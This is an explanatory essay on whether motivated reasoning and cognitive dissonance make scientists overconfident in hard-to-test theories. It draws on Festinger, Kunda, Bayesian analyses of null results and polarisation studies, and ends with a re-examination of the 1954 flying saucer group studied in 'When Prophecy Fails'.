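# Motivated reasoning and cognitive dissonance as sources of unwarranted certainty among scientists working on hard-to-test theories

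## The claim about scientists and the psychology behind it

Motivated reasoning is reasoning influenced by the conclusion a person wants to reach. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs or of having acted against one's beliefs. Psychologists hold that people relieve it by changing one side of the conflict. Both ideas come from experiments on students and other members of the public, but critics of several sciences have since applied them to scientists. They argue that a researcher who has given decades to a theory has a personal stake in its truth and will stay surer of it than the evidence warrants. They make this argument most strongly about theories that nobody can test soon. If a theory about particles too heavy for any existing collider is wrong, for example, no test may show it in its author's lifetime.

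### Who makes the claim

In *Check your Biases* (2019), the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder lists the five biases that she thinks matter most in science, and two of them concern a scientist's own past decisions. One is post-purchase rationalisation, the habit of telling ourselves and others that our earlier decisions were not stupid. She thinks this habit is stronger because we want to avoid dissonance, by which she means any threat to our image of ourselves as rational people. The other is the sunk cost fallacy, the argument that one cannot give up now after investing so much. She blames it for research programmes that continue after they stop being promising, such as supersymmetry (the hypothesis that known particles have heavier partners), string theory (a candidate theory of all matter and forces, built on tiny strings), and the search for dark matter particles, which physicists make heavier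 and more elusive after every failure to find them. In *How scientists can avoid cognitive bias* (2019), she explains that getting out would mean admitting to ourselves that we made a mistake, but she calls group pressure the worst bias in science.

Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studies how group loyalties shape beliefs about risk, is far more careful. Kahan (2015), in *Scientists & identity-protective cognition?*, asks whether scientists dismiss information when accepting it would threaten their place in a group they value, as he and others have found that the public does. He sees a case on each side. Professional training may protect people from this habit. In an experiment he ran with colleagues, judges, lawyers, law students and members of the public interpreted ambiguous statutes that would benefit different parties, for instance a pro-choice or a pro-life clinic. The students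 and the public split along cultural lines, while the judges and lawyers converged. But the same judges and lawyers split as everyone else did on climate change and marijuana, which are outside their profession.

So scientists might be reliable inside their own field. Kahan adds that they might instead converge on positions "so intimately bound up with a field's own sense of identity" that accepting them has become a badge of competence. Training would then not protect people whose professional status depends on a particular factual claim. He calls these "competing plausible conjectures" and asks for experiments. Curry (2015), a climate scientist who reposted his text, wanted them done on climate scientists.

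### Festinger's theory

Leon Festinger, an American social psychologist, published the theory of cognitive dissonance in 1957. He defined a cognition as anything a person knows or believes about the world, themselves or their own behaviour. Two cognitions that bear on each other are dissonant if, taking the two alone, the opposite of one follows from the other. Festinger used "follows" more loosely than logicians do, and what follows for one person may not follow for another with a different upbringing. In his example, someone knows that only friends are nearby but still feels afraid. For a scientist, the two cognitions might be "I have built my career on this theory" and "this theory is false".

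Two things set the strength of dissonance. One is how much the cognitions matter to the person. The other is the share of relevant cognitions that clash with the one in question, each weighted by its importance. If D is the total weight of the clashing ones and C the total weight of those that fit, then

dissonance = D / (D + C)

Festinger gave no units for the weights, so any numbers are only illustrative. Suppose a physicist works on a theory, and the reasons for doing so (its elegance, the regard of colleagues, a problem it solved) have a combined weight of 6. A search then finds nothing, and that result has a weight of 2. Dissonance is 2/(2+6), or 0.25. If a second search also finds nothing, with the same weight, dissonance rises to 4/(4+6), or 0.40.

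Festinger described three ways down from there:

- The physicist can change one of the clashing elements, most obviously by dropping the theory.
- They can add elements that fit. If they come to value the theory for the mathematics it has produced, and that weighs 5, dissonance falls to 4/15, or about 0.27.
- They can decide that the clashing elements matter less. If each null result now weighs 1 instead of 2, dissonance is back at 0.25.

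The second and third routes let a person keep the theory. Festinger thought that people take the route that changes whichever element resists change least. A belief is hard to change when the person keeps encountering the reality it describes (it is hard to persuade oneself that grass is not green) or when many other beliefs fit with it. Where the reality is social, established only by agreement among people, a person can change or keep a belief as long as others agree. Festinger thought that people normally drop beliefs that events plainly refute. He expected exceptions when a belief is hard to give up and fellow believers are at hand to support it. In 1954 he and his colleagues observed such a case in a small group that was waiting for a flood and a flying saucer.

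His formula fits awkwardly with the claim about scientists. Over a long career, a scientist accumulates many reasons that fit with that career, so C is large and one bad result hardly changes the ratio. By the formula alone, a veteran could be untroubled by a null result that would trouble a newcomer. To predict that the veteran suffers more, the theory needs a more personal element.

### Aronson's revision

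Elliot Aronson, who had been Festinger's protégé, argued that the painful conflict is between what a person has done and their view of themselves as competent, decent or smart. In *The Role of Cognitive Dissonance in the Pandemic*, Aronson and Tavris write that people begin to justify a decision the minute they make it, and that each further step makes it harder to admit the first one was wrong. In one of Aronson's best-known experiments, some people had to go through an embarrassing procedure to join a discussion group that the experimenters had designed to be boring. They later said they liked the group far better than did people who had got in with little or no effort. "I'm smart" conflicts with "I went through that for this", and finding the group interesting removes the conflict. A doctorate is also a demanding way to join a group, and may have a similar effect.

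By 1990 most of the laboratory evidence supported Aronson's view. In her review *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) reports that in the standard experiments people changed their attitudes only when they had freely chosen to act and could have foreseen a bad outcome. The change disappeared when the experimenters gave people some other way to feel good about themselves. If that carries over to science, a researcher with several successes should concede a mistake more easily than one whose self-esteem depends on a single theory.

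Threat to the self does not explain everything, because experimenters have since found the same kind of self-justifying behaviour in rats and capuchin monkeys, which presumably do not feel that threat. Such a threat may add to dissonance without being necessary for it. A failed theory also may not be much of a threat. A physicist who took up supersymmetry in the 1980s, on the best arguments of the day, made a reasonable bet and would not be foolish for losing it. Physicists who see it that way may feel little dissonance.

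### Kunda on how people reach the conclusion they want

Dissonance researchers had mostly asked when the discomfort arises and had said little about how people get from the discomfort to a new belief. Kunda took up that question, distinguishing accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer.

People put more effort into reasoning when their goal is accuracy. In experiments, subjects who were told that they would have to justify their judgements to others used more information and were misled less often by first impressions and stereotypes. The instruction helped only if it came before the evidence, and only if subjects had a better method available and knew that it was better.

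Kunda proposes that someone with a directional goal tries to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and does so by searching memory for facts and rules that favour the wanted conclusion. The person doesn't realise that the search is biased, or that a different wish would have turned up different facts. Kunda borrows the phrase "illusion of objectivity" for this state. Because people need a plausible case, they accept conclusions they dislike when they cannot make one for the conclusion they want.

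In her caffeine experiment, for example, subjects read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of it found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Heavy users may have had different beliefs about caffeine to begin with, so this difference alone does not prove anything about motives. But among the men, who presumably held the same beliefs as the women, heavy and light users did not differ. And the women differed only when the article described the risk as serious, so the extra doubt appeared only among the subjects whom the article gave reason to worry.

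In a follow-up with another colleague, Kunda had people judge the methods of a study that linked caffeine to the course of a disease. Subjects threatened by the result named fewer strengths in the study and rated its methods as less sound. They still distinguished its strong points from its weak ones, but rated both lower.

That description also fits a hostile referee. A scientist can find respectable objections far more easily than a coffee drinker can, because predictions usually rest on auxiliary assumptions, the extra assumptions needed to get from a theory to something observable, and an expert knows which of them to blame. Kunda suspected that a strong wish to be accurate might even worsen the bias when combined with a wish for one answer, because the extra effort goes into better justifications. As of 1990, nobody had seriously tested this.

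### Wanting and expecting

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes, whether or not one wants it to be true. For example, a doctor who expects bad news may read an ambiguous scan as bad news without wanting it to be. In scientists, confirmation bias is hard to distinguish from motivated reasoning, because people who have worked on a theory for twenty years generally both believe it and hope it is right.

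Kunda thought that motivated reasoning might work mostly through people's ordinary tendency to look for instances that fit the hypothesis they are testing. A wish may only lead a person to ask "is my theory all right?" instead of "is it in trouble?", and the person then looks for signs that it is all right. She saw a hint of this in the caffeine work, where readers scrutinized the surprising but unthreatening claim that caffeine is good for health as hard as they scrutinized threatening claims. She left open whether motives do anything further, such as keeping a person looking for flaws after the first few objections fail.

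To separate motivated reasoning from confirmation bias, researchers need to compare people who have different stakes but the same prior belief, as with the men and women who read about caffeine. For scientists, that would mean two people with the same training and the same opinion of a theory, only one of whom built a reputation on it. If both dismiss a null result equally readily, confirmation bias is enough to explain their response.

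### The chain

Put together, the claim has six links. A failure at any of them breaks it.

| Link | What one would have to observe |
|---|---|
| Contribution | The scientist freely put years of work into the theory. |
| Identity investment | Their self-image and standing depend on the theory, more than those of equally expert colleagues do. |
| Failed or missing test | A prediction fails, or the evidence they expected does not arrive. |
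| Discomfort | They feel uneasy about it, and the unease shrinks when something else restores their self-image. |
| Discounting of evidence | They judge a result more harshly when it goes against the theory, and more harshly than colleagues who share their opinion but not their stake. |
| Excess credence | Their degree of belief is higher than the evidence and arguments support. |

A chain this long is less likely to occur in full than it seems when told as a story. If the first step occurred and each of the next five had an 80% chance of occurring given the steps before it, the whole sequence would occur about a third of the time.

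The third link covers two different situations. In one, a prediction fails, which directly contradicts the theory. In the other, the theory can't be tested, so someone can work on it for decades without meeting an unwelcome fact, though they will meet colleagues who disagree. Festinger counted disagreement as a source of dissonance, stronger when the critics matter to the person and weaker when many others share the person's view. So in a field without experiments, the discomfort has to come from respected critics, and a large community of supporters can relieve most of it.

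Discomfort is the link that outsiders can least easily see. They usually know that a scientist worked on a theory and still believes in it, and they assume the discomfort that would connect the two. In a text that Mooney reposted as *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Kahan warns that such an argument is circular unless one identifies the goal and the mechanism, because the usefulness of the belief serves as both the explanation and the evidence for it. Anyone can make this kind of argument. The reviewer in Scientific American's *How Physics Lost Its Way* suggested that Hossenfelder stays hopeful about physics because of her own sunk costs. When a reader of *Check your Biases* asked her why supersymmetry and string theory had passed the point of no return and rival programmes had not, she answered that the only way to find out was to reduce the biases and see what happens. That is a fair proposal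 for research, but in making it she conceded that she had no separate measure of how much confidence the theories deserved.

Credence is degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Certainty is unwarranted when credence is higher than the available evidence and arguments support. Scientists can therefore be overconfident in a theory even if it is true. They can also keep working on a theory without being overconfident. For example, a physicist may give a theory a one in ten chance of being true and pursue it because it would be important if true.

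Discounting null results leaves scientists with too much confidence in a theory, and the excess lasts longer when tests are rare. Suppose two physicists each give a false theory a credence of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, and each null result is half as likely if the theory is true as if it is false. The first physicist halves the odds after each null result and has a credence of 0.11 after five. The second finds an excuse each time, treats the result as nine-tenths as likely if the theory is true as if it is false, and still has a credence of 0.70 after five. The difference is unwarranted certainty. The second physicist's credence does fall below 0.15 after thirty null results, but that takes a career at one test a year and three centuries at one a decade.

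If testing stops altogether, the calculation can't settle the question, because neither physicist has a reason to change their confidence. The answer then depends on whether the arguments ever justified a confidence of 0.8.

The economist Robin Hanson explains the effect of the same delay through incentives. *Can Foundational Physics Be Saved?*, his response to Hossenfelder, argues that when theories can be tested against data in much less time than a career lasts, theorists gain by explaining new data. In a "data drought" they can gain more by joining whatever fashion their colleagues find beautiful. In Hanson's account, these rewards are enough to fill a field where data arrive slowly with confident theorists, even if none of them feels discomfort or has a self-image at stake.

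## Other explanations for scientists who do not change their minds

Hanson's incentives are one of several explanations for persistence that don't involve a threatened self-image. The most innocent is that the evidence against the theory was weak and the scientist weighed it correctly. Bayes' rule, which gives how confident a person should be in a claim after new evidence, shows how weak such evidence can be.

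### One null result, then five

Let T be a theory and N a null result, meaning a search that does not find the effect or particle it looked for. The rule is

P(T | N) = P(N | T) × P(T) / [P(N | T) × P(T) + P(N | not T) × P(not T)]

Here P(T) is the credence in the theory before the search, P(N | T) is the probability of a null result if the theory is true, and P(N | not T) is the probability of a null result if it is false.

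Suppose a physicist gives a credence of 0.60 to a theory that predicts a new particle but does not fix its mass, and an experiment looks for the particle without finding it. If the theory is false, there is no such particle, so the probability of a null result is 1. If the theory is true, there is a 30% chance that the particle is light enough for the experiment to produce, so the probability of a null result is still 0.7. The physicist's new credence should be 0.42/(0.42 + 0.40), or about 0.51, so ignoring the result would be only a small error.

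Each further null result of the same kind multiplies the odds by 0.7, so the credence falls to 0.42, 0.34, 0.26 and, after five results in all, 0.20. Someone who still says 0.60 by then has ignored a good deal of evidence, but after one null result an outsider could hardly tell that person from a careful reasoner.

These figures assume that the searches are independent, so that if the theory is true, each has a 30% chance of success whatever the others found. Real searches are seldom independent. If all five cover the same range of masses, a particle too heavy for the first to detect will also be too heavy for the rest, and the credence stays at 0.51. If they overlap only in part, so that each later null result has probability 0.9 when the theory is true, the credence ends at 0.41.

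Dependence between searches can also lower the credence in the theory further. Suppose that the particle, if it exists, is equally likely to lie in any of ten mass ranges, and that each search covers three new ones. After three searches find nothing, only one range is left and the credence is 0.13, compared with 0.34 if the searches were independent. Physicists who agree on the starting credence and on every result can therefore reach very different credences if they disagree about where the particle could be. The same problem arises in Bayesian calculations for supersymmetry.

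### Duhem's problem and the price of a repair

The null result in this example contradicts the combination of the theory and the auxiliary assumption that the particle is light, not the theory alone. Early in the twentieth century, the French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem pointed out that physicists always test hypotheses in groups. When a prediction fails, they learn that at least one hypothesis in the group is wrong, but "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed".

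Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, argued that probability theory nevertheless constrains how scientists should divide the blame for a failed prediction. In the example, the 0.60 credence in the theory before the search consists of 0.18 for the theory with a light particle and 0.42 for the theory with a heavy one. The null result eliminates the 0.18, leaving 0.42 for the theory and 0.40 for its being false. Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives 0.51 and 0.49.

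How much a null result lowers the physicist's credence in the theory depends on how firmly they held the assumption. If they had been 90% sure that the particle would be light, given that the theory was true, one null result would have cut their credence from 0.60 to 0.13. If they had kept the original 30% but started with a credence of 0.90, their credence would have fallen only to 0.86.

Now suppose the theorist responds by publishing a repaired version in which the particle is heavy. This version predicts the null result with certainty, so the result does not seem to count against it. But its prior (the credence before the evidence) was only 0.42, and Bayes' rule again gives 0.51. Anyone who mistakenly treats the repaired version as a new theory with a prior of 0.60, and does so after each of five null results, will still be at 0.60 when the correct figure is 0.20.

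Some repairs lower a theory's odds more than others. If the theory survives each failure only with an extra assumption that its supporters would have given an even chance beforehand, each repair halves the odds, and five repairs leave a credence of about 0.04.

Repairing a theory that conflicts with observations can be reasonable. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, describes two repairs by the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory of gravity predicted, he and the Englishman John Couch Adams proposed that an unseen planet was responsible, and a year later astronomers found Neptune. Le Verrier then explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit in the same way, with a planet called Vulcan. He died convinced that it existed, and several astronomers reported seeing it. Vulcan did not exist, and Einstein's theory of gravity later accounted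 for the anomaly. The failure of the second repair does not imply that Le Verrier was less honest when he proposed it.

Gershman, a psychologist, argues more generally that a strong prior and a supply of plausible auxiliary assumptions make a belief hard to dislodge even in a perfectly rational person. He says it is an unresolved empirical question whether people are rational in this way. Motives can still affect the calculation, because somebody has to choose the probabilities, and a theorist who has just seen a null result can easily decide that heavy particles were always the natural expectation. Only a probability that the theorist wrote down before the search would show whether they had expected this all along.

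### Slow learners

Even people who know the relevant probabilities tend to change their beliefs too little in response to evidence. In the 1960s the psychologist Ward Edwards studied this with bags of poker chips. One bag is 70% red and 30% blue, and another has the proportions reversed. Someone draws twelve chips from a bag chosen at random, replacing each one before drawing the next, and gets eight red and four blue. Most people put the chance that this is the mostly red bag at between 0.7 and 0.8, but it is 0.97.

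Edwards's subjects were too cautious in revising their beliefs about a bag of poker chips, though they had no career stake in the answer. A physicist who is equally cautious might treat each null result as if it had probability 0.85 under the theory instead of 0.7, and after five of them would give the theory a probability of 0.40 instead of 0.20. That certainty would be unwarranted, but motives would not have caused it. The sign of this kind of caution is that the same physicist would also be too slow to accept welcome evidence, such as a discovery.

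### The death penalty experiment

People sometimes seem to do worse than change their minds slowly. In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) reported an experiment in which the same evidence apparently pushed two groups further apart. From 151 Stanford undergraduates they picked 48 with firm and consistent views on the death penalty, half for it and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it does not, along with criticisms of both. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters rated the quality of the study that found deterrence 1.5 and the other −1.6. Opponents rated them −2.1 and −0.3. After reading everything, supporters said they had become 1.5 points more favourable to the death penalty, and opponents said they had become 1.7 points less favourable.

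When the students had seen only a card with a study's result, both camps reported that their views had shifted toward that result. Their views moved apart only after they read how the study was done and what critics said about it.

Later work supports half of the finding and undermines the other half. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2018) gave 683 people pairs of reports on the death penalty, randomly choosing whether each report was favourable, unfavourable or inconclusive. Seeing two favourable reports instead of two unfavourable ones raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale, among both supporters and opponents of the death penalty.

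In an appendix, Guess and Coppock (2020) looked at the 118 of these people who, like the Stanford students, saw one report of each kind. When they asked people how much their views had changed, they got the old results almost exactly, including the lopsided quality ratings. But no replication that compared people's answers before and after the reading has found polarisation. Guess and Coppock also point out that the 1979 study had no control group. Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao had already concluded in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) that polarisation after mixed evidence is real but infrequent.

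People rate studies they dislike as weaker, but they usually still shift their views somewhat toward the findings. Scientists may well do the same, in which case a scathing review of a result that contradicts the reviewer's view is weak evidence of how much the result changed the reviewer's mind.

### Can it be reasonable to move apart?

In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly (2008) asked whether people who do polarise are being unreasonable. He assumed that polarisation was common, which now looks doubtful, but his analysis does not depend on that assumption.

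Kelly first considers a dogmatist, who reasons that any evidence against a true belief must be misleading and so ignores it. Kelly objects by imagining two equally reliable authorities who contradict each other. The dogmatist would believe whichever one they consulted first, even if they chose that one only because the office was closer, and it makes no sense for a justified belief to depend on that. Lord and his colleagues had suggested a milder policy, that people with a well-founded belief may reasonably put more trust in studies that agree with it. Kelly rejects this too, because what people believe would still depend on the order in which they got the evidence.

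Bayes' rule passes Kelly's test because multiplying the odds by the same numbers in a different order gives the same product. A scientist using the rule can doubt a study because its result is surprising, but if the study clashes with an older one, the scientist should also trust the older one less. Kelly's objection applies to scientists who only ever doubt the newer result.

But according to Kelly, people in these experiments pay more attention to evidence against their views than to evidence for them, and they often find real flaws in the opposing evidence. A real flaw counts against the evidence whatever led someone to look for it. The philosopher Robert Nozick openly wanted to find mistakes in arguments that we lack knowledge or free will, and Kelly says that any genuine mistake he found would be as good a reason to reject an argument as the same mistake found by a sceptic who had hoped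 the argument was sound.

People also look harder for other explanations of facts that do not suit them. When a state with the death penalty has fewer murders than its neighbour, a supporter of the penalty credits deterrence and looks no further, while an opponent wonders what else differs between the two states. If the opponent thinks of a plausible alternative, the figures support deterrence less strongly for that person, because the strength of evidence for a hypothesis depends on which rival hypotheses one knows about. The two people then have the same data but different total evidence, and each may be responding reasonably to what they have. Kelly compares this with ordinary scientific practice, in which researchers work on anomalies rather than on what their theory already explains.

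This defence has a condition that matters for scientists, most of whom have at least heard of confirmation bias. Kelly holds that people who know about the effect should become less confident in their long-held beliefs, because they can tell which way their arguments are likely to lean. A theorist who has spent thirty years finding faults in unfavourable results has probably found some real ones, but has also collected a biased sample of arguments. Even if all the objections are sound, the theorist may still be too confident overall.

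Benoît and Dubra (2016) defend polarisation more strongly in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, arguing that it is consistent with an unbiased evaluation of the evidence. Gershman describes one way this could happen. A reader who suspects researchers of slanting their findings may take an unwelcome study as further evidence of the slant and end up more certain than before.

Gershman's account also weakens what might seem the clearest evidence of motivated reasoning, that people learn more from good news than from bad. In an experiment by Eil and Rao, people guessed how they ranked for intelligence and looks and then received feedback. They updated about as Bayes' rule requires when the news was good, and too little when it was bad. Vanity could explain this, but Gershman argues that people with a high opinion of themselves, whatever its basis, have reason to suspect that a bad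 rating came from a bad judge.

He and his colleagues tested the idea with a game in which players chose between two mines, hoping for gold. Some players knew that a bandit would sometimes swap the mine's contents for rocks, and others that a tycoon would sometimes swap them for gold. Players learned more from bad outcomes when the tycoon might intervene than when the bandit might, as a rational learner should. But across the whole game they still learned more from good outcomes, so the rational account did not fully explain how they learned.

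### Who enters a field, and who can afford to leave

Most people who take up a theory do so because they already find it convincing. Imagine 100 graduate students, of whom 30 give a theory a credence of 0.7 and 70 give it 0.1. Their average is 0.28. If only the 30 go to work on it, a survey of specialists a year later will show an average of 0.7, before any of them has invested enough in the theory for their self-image to depend on it. Those who lose faith later will tend to leave, so surveys of specialists will not include them either.

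Self-selection may be harmless, since the students who join a field may have understood something that the others missed. But it can also produce excess confidence by itself. If students' guesses about how likely a theory is to be true scatter around a sensible value, those who join will mostly be those who guessed too high. To tell this apart from motivated reasoning, researchers would have to question people before they choose a field and again years later. If self-selection alone explains their confidence, it should be high from the start and not grow with the years of work.

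Scientists can have financial reasons to stay with a theory, whatever they believe about it. On her blog, Backreaction, Hossenfelder points out that scientists need documented expertise to get a grant and experience in a topic to get hired to work on it. She concludes that they have little choice but to keep claiming that their direction is promising. She adds that tenure doesn't remove this pressure, because most researchers lack it and those who have it still need grants.

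One of her readers objected that scientists had the same biases in the decades when physics was advancing fast. This is a fair objection to any explanation based on human nature alone, and it seems to favour explanations based on incentives, which do change. Another commenter blamed physics becoming large and bureaucratic after the Second World War. This timing fits poorly, because the same commenter dates the last great theoretical ideas to the years before 1980, well after that change began.

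The strongest form of the incentive explanation does not require scientists to hold false beliefs. A physicist may privately think a theory has a 20% chance of being true, but write another optimistic grant proposal for it because retraining would take years. If that is common, scientists who no longer need grants should speak more freely about their doubts than colleagues who do.

### Saying more than one believes

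Even without money at stake, a scientist may have good reason to defend a theory they do not fully believe. Dang and Bright (2021) argue this in *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors* about what they call public avowals, the claims that scientists make to other scientists in papers, talks and preprints. They imagine a scientist, Zahra, who arrives at a striking hypothesis by sound methods. She knows that the existing research is on balance against it and does not fully believe it, but she publishes and argues for it anyway. Later work proves it false. Dang and Bright think she behaved as she should.

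Their historical example is the British physicist William Henry Bragg. Between 1907 and 1912 he argued in print that X-rays and gamma rays consist of material particles, each a positive and a negative charge bound together. Most physicists thought the rays were pulses in the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Bragg knew that experiments by his rival Charles Barkla were evidence against his theory, but in 1908 he wrote to *Nature* that there was "experimental proof" that gamma rays were material, and that this "almost surely" brought a similar proof for X-rays. In 1910 he told the German physicist Arnold Sommerfeld privately that he did not wish to be "dogmatic" about his model and that it was only the best available. Two years later an experiment showed that crystals diffract X-rays, which could not happen if the rays were the particles he described.

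Dang and Bright see a benefit in scientists publishing conclusions that go beyond the total evidence. Bragg worked with high-energy X-rays, which behave more like particles, and Barkla with low-energy ones, which behave more like waves. Because each published a conclusion that went too far, physicists discovered that the way of producing X-rays changes their energy. More generally, a field in which people pursue different approaches will always contain papers that contradict each other, and if scientists published only what the total evidence supported, few surprising ideas would be considered. Dang and Bright propose that a scientist may put forward a conclusion if their own properly conducted study, together with the literature their field expects them to have read, would justify it.

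Bragg's letter is weaker evidence than Dang and Bright suggest. He could call something "the best model at present" and still believe it to a fair degree, and he may have sounded more modest than he was because he was writing to an eminent colleague. One letter cannot show how often scientists privately doubt what they publish. Dang and Bright's defence also covers only what scientists tell each other. They hold statements to policy-makers and the general public to a stricter standard, so a physicist who overstates a theory in a newspaper cannot use this defence.

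Unwarranted certainty is very hard to measure because papers and conference talks show what scientists argue for, but not how confident they privately are. Asking scientists anonymously for a probability would be better, though still imperfect.

### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these explanations may be true of the same person, and they usually lead to the same behaviour. They differ in three things that researchers could observe: the effect of personal stake when people start out equally confident in a theory, how people treat good news about the theory compared with bad, and whether they are as confident in private as in public. Motivated reasoning, as Kunda describes it, is sincere, so private and public belief should agree.

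| Explanation | Personal stake | Good news and bad news | Private and public belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated reasoning | Those with more at stake are more confident | People with a stake treat bad news more harshly than others do | Same |
| Reasonable priors | No effect once starting credence is equal | People doubt whatever surprises them, good or bad | Same |
| Slow updating | No effect | Both kinds of news move people too little | Same |
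| Extra scrutiny of unwelcome results | No effect once starting credence is equal | Bad news attracts more objections, many of them sound | Same |
| Self-selection | Confidence is high on entry and does not grow with years of work | No difference after entry | Same |
| Career and funding incentives | Depends on jobs and grants, and fades when people no longer need them | People publicise good news and play down bad news | Public confidence is higher |
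| Public advocacy | People argue hardest for their own proposals, even with secure jobs | People contest bad news in print and may accept it privately | Public confidence is higher |

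## The flying saucer group of 1954

In 1954 Festinger and his colleagues observed a small group that was waiting for a flood and a flying saucer. The group became the best-known illustration of dissonance theory. If the observers' account is right, people who have sacrificed a great deal for a belief can believe it more firmly after seeing it plainly refuted, and critics of physics could cite the group as a vivid precedent. But in 2025 a researcher who had read Festinger's files argued that most of the account is false.

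### The story in the 1956 book

In *When Prophecy Fails*, Festinger, Riecken and Schachter (1956) described the followers of Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago whom they called Mrs Keech. She believed that beings from other planets wrote messages through her hand, warning of a great flood on 21 December 1954. Flying saucers would collect the believers the day before. Her chief supporters were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian, both former missionaries. After a newspaper reported the prediction, the three psychologists and several paid observers joined the group, posing as believers.

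The psychologists already had a theory to test. Shayla Love writes in her *New Yorker* article *Is Cognitive Dissonance Actually a Thing?* (2025) that Festinger had been puzzled by rumours after a 1934 earthquake in India. People in areas that had escaped the worst damage spread stories that a bigger disaster was coming, and he reasoned that the stories justified a fear they already felt. In the foreword to their 1956 book, the psychologists wrote that they had relied mainly on historical records until they came across Martin's group by chance, before its prophecy failed.

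They expected a refuted belief to grow stronger, and its believers to start recruiting, only under five conditions:

1. The person holds the belief with deep conviction, and it affects how they act.
2. They have committed themselves to it by doing something that is hard to undo.
3. The belief is specific enough for events to refute it unequivocally.
4. Such events occur, and the person recognises them.
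5. The person has the support of other believers.

People who are convinced of a belief and have made sacrifices for it find it hard to give up, even when a plain refutation makes it hard to keep. If their friends still believe, they can explain the refutation away together, and each new convert gives them another reason to think the belief was right.

On 20 December the believers gathered at Martin's house. They had practised a password ("I left my hat at home") and removed all the metal from their clothes. Martin told them several times to hurry out to the backyard, but no saucer came. Early the next morning she received a message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. The group had refused most interviews until then, but its members now contacted the press to share this "Christmas message". They also announced that they would sing carols on Christmas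 Eve, hoping that the saucers were only late.

Festinger and his colleagues interpreted this turn to publicity as the recruiting they had predicted. They wrote that Martin and the Laugheads kept a faith that was "firm, unshaken and lasting", and they blamed the group's break-up on legal trouble. Martin fled the Chicago area because she faced commitment to a mental hospital, and the Laugheads had to fight for custody of their children.

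### What Kelly found in Festinger's papers

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, compared the book with UFO magazines of the time and with the researchers' notes from a newly unsealed box of Festinger's papers. This Thomas Kelly is a political scientist by training, not the philosopher of the same name who wrote about polarisation.

His first objection concerns recruiting before the date. The psychologists' argument depended on there having been little of it, and Festinger later described a single "brief spurt" in August and September. Kelly found a steady effort from the spring on. In April Martin wrote down messages that told her to spread what she was learning. In August Charles Laughead sent the prophecy to more than fifty editors and publishers. The psychologists wrote that apparently none of them printed it, but a saucer magazine called *Roundhouse* published it in September,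 along with Laughead's announcement of a coming book of Martin's teachings. Martin also tried to win over local high school students, and parents complained. On 18 December Riecken himself noted "a great deal of proselytizing".

The December evidence is more ambiguous than the rest. By the 18th, newspapers had made the group famous and the saucers had already failed to arrive once when expected, so the psychologists could interpret the group's recruiting in those days as a response to disappointment. Kelly objects that they applied this interpretation selectively. When a cemetery plot salesman visited in early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to him. The book treats his visit as a curiosity, but uses a similar lecture given to an air force sergeant on 18 December to illustrate the group's recruiting technique.

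The letters and articles of the spring and summer show that the group was already recruiting then. It is harder to say whether recruiting increased after the 21st, because nobody counted attempts week by week. But Marsh Ray, an observer who arrived on Christmas Day, reported seeing no recruitment.

Kelly also found that the observers interfered far more than the book describes. They and the authors made up about a third of the membership, according to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, and the believers took their arrival as a sign. One observer, Liz Williams, introduced herself with an invented dream in which a shining man rescued her from a flood. Martin repeated the story as confirmation of her own prophecy.

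Riecken had the most influence. Martin called him Brother Henry and told him he was God's favourite son. Riecken noted that he could have taken over the movement if he had had a message to bring. After the saucers failed to come, Martin offered a first explanation. Riecken mocked it as "pretty dense", pressed people to admit that the prophecy had failed, and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken asked for help with his doubts. Laughead replied that he had given up "just about everything" and cut every tie. "I can't afford to doubt," he said. Riecken went back inside and said his doubts were gone. Martin, who had been in despair, brightened and began to write the Christmas message.

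Kelly concludes that Riecken drove these events, and writes in his abstract that Riecken admitted he had "precipitated" the climax of the study. In the note that Kelly quotes, Riecken claimed only to have set off "quite a scene" in the house. Martin had also begun to explain the failure away before Riecken stepped in. Riecken probably changed the message and the mood, but this doesn't show that the group would have admitted defeat without him.

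Laughead's speech is the closest thing in the notes to what dissonance theorists describe, because he gives his sacrifices as the reason he has to believe. But a man he revered had just begged him for reassurance, and that alone could have prompted a speech about faith.

Kelly's third point is that the followers soon stopped believing in the prophecy. In 1955 Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine, *The Saucerian*, that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically". Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted. The other followers scattered. Martin took the name Sister Thedra and taught new students for decades. Her followers later compiled 24 volumes of teachings, none of which describes the 1954 prediction or the Christmas message.

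Kelly calls this recanting, which is too strong a word. Martin had sent people into the yard to meet a saucer, but she later said she had never expected a physical one. She gave up the prediction by changing her account of what it had been. Kelly found no recantation by the Laugheads, who did not mention the prophecy in places where they could easily have defended it.

Festinger's later account of the group contradicts his earlier one. In their 1956 book, he and his co-authors reported that 33 people had attended the meetings in Michigan, of whom eight were heavily committed, seven had some doubts and eighteen could "hardly be called members". They also described followers who left before the last deadline. A year later, in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance*, Festinger wrote of 25 to 30 people who "believed completely" in the messages and whose conviction did not seem to waver. The later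 account fits his theory better.

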